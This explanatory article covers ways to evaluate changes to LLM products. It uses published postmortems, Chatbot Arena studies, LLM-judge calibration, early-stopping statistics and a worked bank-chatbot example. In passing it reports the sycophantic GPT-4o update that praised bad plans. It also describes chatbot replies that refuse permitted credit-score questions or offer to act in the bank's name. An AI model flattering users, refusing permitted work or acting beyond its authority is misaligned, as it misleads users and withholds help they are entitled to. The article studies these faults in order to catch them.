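| What the formal tests lacked | A measure of sycophancy | Sensitivity to intermittent faults, and continuous runs on the live service | A broad enough set of tasks, and a check of resumed sessions |
| Time until a fix | About five days | 30 days for the routing fault, 44 on every platform | 34, 15 and 4 days |
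| Main remedies | Sycophancy evaluations, and launch decisions that can rest on qualitative signals | More sensitive evaluations on the live service | Broader evaluations for every prompt change, soak periods, gradual rollouts, and more staff on the public version |

How quickly each fault was fixed depended partly on how widespread and recognizable it was. Every ChatGPT user on GPT-4o got the sycophantic model at about the same time, and many described the same behavior. The routing fault at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, and its symptoms looked like ordinary bad answers.

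After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the product less intelligent. A soak period means running a change under limited conditions for a set time before releasing it more widely. A gradual rollout means giving the change to a small share of users and increasing the share if no problems appear.

Both limit the number of people a fault can harm, but they also leave the team with less evidence. If the bank gives a new prompt to 5% of its thousand daily conversations, a fault that affects 2% of replies will produce about one bad reply a day. Someone would have to be looking for a pattern to notice one, and even then it might take a week or more. Anthropic's routing fault amounted to an accidental gradual rollout. It affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks, and the company didn't find it before that share increased.

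The length of a soak period matters less than what the team tests and measures during it. A month of short test sessions would not have revealed a bug that starts after an hour's break. OpenAI's A/B test was already a limited release, and running it longer with the same measures would probably have kept showing that people liked the model.

### Doubts that nobody hears about

These episodes became well known because the people who complained were right. If a tester says a model feels off and the launch then goes well, the company has no reason to publish a postmortem. The public also rarely hears about bad updates that a formal evaluation stops before release. The three published cases can show that scores sometimes miss faults that people notice, but not how often a tester's doubt is justified.

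Estimating that requires cases where nothing was wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found many on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose the better answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

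For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A simple model shows how this can happen when the answers stay the same. If a voter sees the quality of the two answers as $q_a$ and $q_b$, and accepts only answers of at least quality $r$, the voter rejects both when

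$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

As $r$ rises, the voter rejects more pairs but can still tell which answer is better. The votes fit this pattern. In 2024, rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

The voters wrote their own prompts, so they may have been asking harder questions. When the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, difficulty and length, and for other recorded features, the monthly increase fell only to 1.57 points. The data did not include the text of the prompts, so unrecorded differences could still explain some of the remaining increase. The models had not got worse, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people had raised their standards or were simply reading more carefully.

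When each model was tracked separately, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes. Chen and colleagues then estimated each month's general change from pairs that did not include the model in question. Subtracting that change reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so tracking each model separately would have been very misleading.

How quickly complaints rise can help a company judge their cause. Standards that rise by less than two points a month could account for much of a slow increase in dissatisfaction over a year, but not for a wave of protest within two days of a release, as happened with GPT-4o. A sudden increase doesn't prove that a model changed, though, because rejections of unchanged models also jumped by five points around the time one new model joined the site.

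Users also often complain when nothing in particular has happened. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to classify Reddit posts about AI systems and found that 38% were negative and 20% were positive. The negative share of posts about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, even though that period included the faults of August and September 2025. The general mood among users is therefore a poor way to detect a technical fault.

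### Complaints that measurement did not bear out

In 2024, many Reddit users agreed with a post claiming that Claude had become much less capable. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the systems that ran it. The complaint was probably a false alarm, but the evidence for that comes from Anthropic itself. The company's evaluations failed to show real faults a year later, so its 2024 finding is only moderately reassuring.

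Outside measurements can be less reliable than the complaints they are supposed to test. In April 2026, the team behind the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* explains that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. According to the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, the results on the six shared tasks had barely changed. Claude Code did have problems that month, but this comparison was not evidence of them.

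A fair comparison would have used the same questions both times and counted the answers that got better or worse, as the bank did with its two prompts. A user who finds one prompt that no longer works may not have looked for others that now work better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found that such a comparison could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3%, given enough questions, and did not flag changes that in theory do not affect a model's output.

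Investigating user complaints thoroughly can take a lot of work. Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup customers used, removed more than 60 internal feature settings and had a group of engineers spend a week solely on proposing and testing explanations. The team also sorted through more than 100 reported issues a day.

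The engineers found some smaller faults but no single large one that explained a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, answers lost accuracy when the software had to summarize a long conversation repeatedly, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex with more complicated setups than before, which could make the same product perform worse.

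The investigation missed at least one real bug. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes a security measure, first released on October 1, 2025, that removed settings some programs needed to find their fast mathematical libraries. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The bug affected only certain setups, and OpenAI fixed it in January 2026, after the developer reported the cause. It can't have caused the complaints from September, but it may have caused some of the later ones. The investigation's result is therefore better described as "no large fault found" than as "false alarm".

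### The cost of obeying every doubt

In an invented example, a company blocks every release that makes a tester uneasy. It prepares 100 updates with good scores, five of which have a serious hidden fault. Testers are uneasy about four of the five faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones.

The testers are four times as likely to doubt a faulty update as a sound one, but only 4 of their 23 doubts, or 17%, are justified. Blocking all 23 updates would prevent four bad releases and hold back 19 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than 4.75 times as much harm as holding back a good one.

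A bad release may well do that much harm if hundreds of millions of people use the model, some of them for deeply personal advice, but a bank's new greeting probably won't. If every doubt stopped a launch, testers might also become reluctant to mention weaker doubts.

The company can instead investigate briefly when a tester doubts an update. Suppose a targeted test confirms three of the four real faults and wrongly flags two of the 19 sound updates. The company then blocks five updates, three of which are faulty, and releases the other 18 after a short delay. It still releases two faulty updates, one that the test missed and one that no tester doubted.

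Deciding what to test is the hard part. OpenAI's testers could have pointed to particular replies that felt wrong, and colleagues could have compared them with the old model's replies to the same messages. If the new model praised bad plans more often, the team could have counted those cases. This might not have worked, since the testers may have been reacting to phrasing unrelated to sycophancy.

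Companies could also write down every doubt before a launch, including those they overrule, and check a few months later which ones were right. This would replace the invented numbers above with real ones. It would also give testers the clear feedback they need to develop reliable intuition.

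## Ways to get systematic evidence faster

The bank's developer needs a check that is more thorough than reading ten replies but takes less time than 30 hours of human grading. Some methods make reading more systematic, and others reduce the work of building, grading or running a test set.

### From notes to counted failures

A developer who reads 50 replies without taking notes will struggle to say a week later which fault was most common. Error analysis involves recording the faults while reading and counting how often each one occurs. Husain and Shankar consider it the most important activity in evaluation.

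The team collects about 100 varied transcripts. Someone who knows the customers reads at least 30 of them and writes a free-form note about anything that makes the product less useful. If a transcript shows several failures, the reader can note just the first, because it often causes the later ones. The reader then groups similar notes into failure types, counts how often each type occurs, and keeps reading until new transcripts stop adding or changing types.

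Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed list of criteria first, because readers following a list can overlook problems that aren't on it. They also tell readers to record faults unrelated to the model and to leave the causes for later. The bank's count might look like this.

| Failure type | Transcripts, out of 100 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a question the bank wants answered | 9 | Edit the prompt and add test questions |
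| Adds advice nobody asked for | 7 | Edit the prompt, then see whether the fault persists |
| Has no link to the appointment form | 6 | Build the link |
| Quotes last year's fee | 4 | Correct the document and add an automatic check |

After the first 30 transcripts, a language model can search the rest for similar failures and suggest how to group them. Husain and Shankar want a person to check every suggestion, because a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" in the same group although the two problems need different fixes.

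The counts are rough. If the 100 transcripts are a random sample, nine failures give a 95% interval of about 5% to 16% for the failure rate. If the team chose transcripts for variety or because customers had complained, the counts don't show how common each fault is. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random transcripts in every batch. They also suggest that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert decide what counts as a failure. This avoids long arguments, but it makes the results depend on one person's taste.

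### Small test sets from real failures

According to Anthropic, teams put off building a test set because they think they need hundreds of tasks. It advises starting with 20 to 50, which is easier than it sounds because the first tasks can be the checks a team already does by hand before a release. The bug tracker and support queue can supply more. The bank's developer can start a formal evaluation by saving the ten questions already typed into the chatbot, with a note of what each reply should do.

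A starter set, like the bank's 300 questions, needs some requests that the chatbot should decline. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. The bank could pair a question about credit scores and job applications with a request to rewrite a job application.

A starter set stops being enough when the effects of edits become small. Suppose a new prompt improves $k$ replies and makes none worse. If the two prompts were equally good, a result this one-sided in either direction would have a probability of

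$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

This falls below 5% only when $k$ is at least six. Six replies are 20% of a 30-question set but 2% of a 300-question set. With 30 questions, a 15-point gain could plausibly be chance even if no reply got worse.

A single grading fault also matters more in a small set, so someone should read the failures. Grading faults can distort scores on larger sets too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher found unclear tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and used a less restrictive agent setup, the score was 95%.

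Anthropic recommends writing tests before building a feature, since this forces a team to define success. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests first, because teams can't predict how a language model will fail and may test for imaginary problems. They make an exception for clear rules, such as never mentioning a competitor. The bank can follow both pieces of advice by writing a test for "never promise a loan" immediately and waiting until it has real replies to write tests for tone.

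### Test sets that grow with the prompt

After interviewing practitioners, Lee and Kahng built software that adds to the test set each time someone corrects the prompt. For the bank's chatbot, the software works in five steps.

1. A language model reads the current prompt and writes questions that the chatbot may handle badly. The developer marks the reply to the credit-score question as incorrect.
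2. The developer explains why, either by choosing one of two suggested reasons or by writing a new one. Here the reason is that the chatbot should answer credit-score questions even when they mention a job.
3. The software writes three similar questions, and the developer labels the replies to find out whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The software suggests a new line for the prompt, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.
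5. All the labeled questions join the test set. The software runs the new prompt on the whole set, and an LLM judge that has seen the developer's earlier labels grades the replies.

Evaluating 50 examples took 52.8 seconds one at a time and 3.4 seconds with 20 running in parallel, which is fast enough for a developer to repeat after every edit.

Lee and Kahng first tested the method with four imaginary users who had fixed rules about which online comments were acceptable. About 64% of the comments the software generated exposed a disagreement between the chatbot and the user's rules, compared with 50% of those from a prompt that simply asked for comments that would make the model fail, and 3% of ordinary comments. One round of corrections raised the chatbot's agreement with the users on 20 real comments from 40% to 50%, but only to 43% without the reasons and similar examples. After eight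 rounds, agreement had leveled off at about 59%.

They then asked 16 university students to write prompts for moderating comments. Each student spent up to ten minutes with the full software and up to ten with a plain editor, on different topics and in varying order.

| | Plain editor | Full software |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test set | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of test questions that exposed a failure | 27% | 52% |
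| Prompt versions saved | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Agreement with the student's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The students measured agreement with the model by labeling 20 comments after each session. An F1 score of 1 would mean that the model flagged exactly the comments the student considered unacceptable. The difference between 0.56 and 0.69 was statistically significant, but with only 20 comments, a single one can noticeably change a score. If a student rejects six comments and the model flags four of them plus one acceptable comment, F1 is 0.73. If the model also flags a fifth of the six, F1 rises to 0.83.

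The plain editor had none of the automatic suggestions, so the trial can't show which part of the software helped. The students' task, sorting comments into two groups, was also simpler than judging a bank's advice. Some students found the generated examples too similar, and one worried that people would stop thinking for themselves and leave the decisions to the LLM judge.

The software is good at keeping old failures from returning, but the developer edits the prompt to fix the answers to the questions in the set, so the bank still needs new questions to check the pass rate.

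### Correcting an LLM judge's pass rate

Grading errors shift an LLM judge's pass rate, but a team that has measured the errors can correct for them. Suppose people label a sample of replies, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Its pass rate would be 30% if every reply were bad and 90% if every reply were good. If the judge accepts 80% of the bank's replies, that is five-sixths of the way between the two, so the estimated share of good ones is

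$$\theta = \frac{0.80 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} \approx 83\%$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. This judge's estimate of the share of good replies would be right on average only if 75% of replies were good. It would rate 60% of replies as good for a chatbot with 50% good replies, and 87% for one with 95%.

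The team also has to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the team estimated the judge's acceptance rates of 90% and 30% from 100 good and 100 bad replies, and the judge accepted 240 of 300 new ones. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 96% for the share of good replies. If people had instead graded 200 of the new replies and found 83% good, the interval would have extended only about five points either way.

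For a single measurement, then, the bank would do better to use its labels on the replies themselves. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. Human labels alone were more precise than any of the corrected judges, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini, once corrected, was more precise than human labels alone.

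Calibration is most worthwhile when a team can reuse the same labels for many versions, which works only if the judge makes the same errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where the errors differed. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels widened that gap to 33 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did better with Qwen's.

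The correction can make an error worse because it divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates. Suppose the bank's new prompt raises the share of good replies from 85% to 90% but also makes replies longer. The judge accepts 20% of bad replies from both versions. It accepts 95% of good replies from the old prompt but only 88% from the new one, because it tends to reject longer replies. The raw pass rate falls from about 84% to 81%. Correcting both pass rates with the old labels gives 85% and 82%, which makes the false decline slightly larger.

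Two prompts for one model probably differ less than two models do, but the bank should still label some replies from each version. It can then estimate each version's share of good replies as

$$\text{human rate on the sample} + (\text{judge's rate on all} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

Suppose people accept 53 of 60 randomly chosen replies from the new prompt (88%). The judge accepts 48 of the same 60 (80%) and 81% of all 300. The estimate for all 300 is $88 + (81 - 80) = 89\%$. Lee and colleagues warn that this method is biased if the share of good replies differs between the labeled replies and the replies under test. Drawing the labeled sample at random from the replies under test avoids this problem. In Fiedler's comparison, a refined version of the method with separate labels for each model correctly found Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead as about 15 points.

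A well-designed judge needs less correction. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each failure type, a pass-or-fail verdict and 100 to 200 labeled examples per type. The developer can put 10–20% of the examples in the judge's prompt, use 40–45% to improve it and save the rest for one final test. Without that test, the developer could keep rewording the prompt until the judge matched the labels by chance. Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" instead of guessing when it lacks information.

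A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Fiedler cites a 2025 benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. Researchers have also found that judges can be swayed by answer order, answer length and a preference for their own writing. A judge's accuracy on someone else's task is therefore a poor substitute for checking it against a sample of the bank's own labels.

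### When a judge's warning has no effect

A judge can notice a fault that then has no effect on the release process. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. In one batch, the automated check that decided whether a conversation passed caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects.

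In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm an order. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

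Connecting the judge's notes to the release check would have helped, but blocking a release after every note might have caused many false alarms. The judge wrote a note for 57% of the conversations, and Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword without reporting how many described real defects. The study covers one product from one company, so the exact catch rates may not apply elsewhere. Any team can look for the same fault by giving its system a few replies known to be bad and seeing whether the release stops.

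### Running fewer tests

For agents that take many steps, running the tests can cost more than grading them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on getting similar results from less testing. On several well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those from the full set, because many questions separate strong and weak models in the same way. A typical method groups similar questions, runs one from each group and weights each result by the size of its group.

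Ling and colleagues found no fraction of questions that can always be removed safely. A subset can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. This is a serious problem for the bank because its two prompts are very similar. If it ran a random 60 of its 300 questions, it would have about a 26% chance of missing all six replies that got worse.

Adaptive testing chooses each question on the basis of earlier answers, as some school exams do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its common form, a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

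$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Here $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. A question that the model is almost certain to pass reveals little about its ability, so the software tends to choose questions close to the model's estimated ability. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, cites research in which this approach used up to 90% fewer questions.

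The software needs the answers of many earlier models to estimate $a_j$ and $b_j$, and the bank has no such records for its private questions. Adaptive testing also has to wait for each result, so it can take longer than running a larger fixed set in parallel.

Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, instead built a tool that stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. By default it uses a 97% interval, and in his experiments it stopped when the interval was less than five points wide or had almost stopped shrinking. In nine tests with about 200 questions and ten runs of each, the tool would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs. The scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

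Savings this large depend on having many runs to remove, so a team that asks each question only once has much less to gain. In the shortest case, the tool stopped after 54 runs, so it can't have tried all the questions. That many runs may be enough to estimate an average score, but they could easily miss a rare fault. In a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

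Stopping early can also produce false alarms when a team compares two versions. If the team checks an ordinary significance test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the team checks.

The idea resembles a series of fair bets. The bank begins with one imaginary dollar and bets that the new prompt is worse. It multiplies its money by 1.6 whenever a reply gets worse and by 0.4 whenever one gets better, and ignores unchanged replies. After $w$ worse replies and $b$ better ones, it has

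$$K = 1.6^{w} \times 0.4^{b}$$

If the two prompts are equally good, the bank neither gains nor loses on average, and the chance that $K$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Six worse replies and no better ones give $K \approx 17$, which is too low to stop, but a seventh worse reply raises $K$ to about 27, so the bank can stop and reject the prompt.

Early stopping is most useful for rejecting a clearly bad change, because a short run can't rule out a rare fault. The bank's full run costs only $27 and takes minutes in parallel, so the bank has little reason to skip questions. For an agent that costs several dollars per task, the savings could be large.

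### Turning impressions into measured traits

A reader may feel that the new replies are "colder" without knowing whether the difference is real. In 2024, Dunlap and colleagues built VibeCheck, a program that looks for and measures such differences. A language model compares pairs of outputs and suggests traits that distinguish them, such as formality or humor. A panel of LLM judges then decides which output in each pair shows more of each trait. A trait is useful if the judges agree on it, it separates the two models, and it helps predict which output people prefer.

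The program compared conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 and described Llama as friendlier and funnier. The traits it found were much better at predicting which model had written an answer (80% accuracy) than at predicting which answer people preferred (61%, where guessing would give 50%).

Vibe Checker (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for code. It adds requirements, such as style rules, to programming tasks and uses ordinary programs to check whether the code meets them. Across 31 models, a score that combined whether the code worked with whether it met these requirements matched human preferences better than either measure alone. Itzhak and colleagues' automated vibe-testing went further by adapting both the questions and the criteria to different users.

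The bank could use the same approach on a small scale. If a tester finds the new replies colder, two colleagues can compare 30 unlabeled pairs and mark the colder reply in each. If they agree and usually choose the new prompt's reply, the impression is probably right, though this doesn't show whether customers mind.

### The bank's new line, from edit to release

A team can combine these methods into a routine short enough to use for a one-line prompt change. The team decides what would stop the release before looking at any results, because people can easily excuse a fault after seeing a good score.

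| Step | What the team reads or runs | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted reading | Ten questions related to the change, with unlabeled old and new replies | The new prompt still refuses credit-score questions, or makes a promise in the bank's name |
| Starter set | 40 past failures, graded by code | An old failure returns and persists when repeated |
| Full test set | 300 questions, 200 graded by code and 100 by an LLM judge | More replies get worse than better, or one group of customers does clearly worse |
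| Reading the changes | Every reply whose grade changed, and 20 random passing replies | A confirmed wrong fee, unsafe advice or other serious fault |
| New questions | 50 recent customer questions that nobody used for editing | A serious fault, or several faults of the same kind |

The ten questions include the original one, several that mention a home or a divorce, and a few that the chatbot should still decline. The developer runs the original question five times, since one good reply could be luck. The replies are fine except that the chatbot offers to write to a landlord in the bank's name, which stops the release. The developer limits the new line to advice and adds the landlord question to the starter set.

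With the corrected line, all 40 past failures pass. On the full set, 15 replies improve and six get worse. The developer reads all 21 pairs and finds that the judge was wrong about one of the six. The developer then runs the other five questions five times with each prompt. Three fail about equally often with both prompts, while two fail every time with the new prompt and never with the old one. In those two questions, a customer mentions a credit check while asking for a cover letter, and the chatbot writes the letter.

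The bank had not listed unwanted cover letters as a reason to stop a release, so the developer could accept the fault. But fixing it takes only one more sentence in the prompt, so the developer adds the sentence and runs both test sets again. Because the prompt is now partly tuned to these questions, a member of the support staff then reads replies to 50 new ones. If all 50 replies are good, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for such questions is about 6%.

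If that person finds the tone slightly off, the team compares 30 pairs before deciding. Without that extra comparison, the routine takes about two hours of reading, at about a minute per reply, and costs roughly $60 in computing. The bank then uses the new prompt for a small share of customers and adds any confirmed complaint to the starter set.
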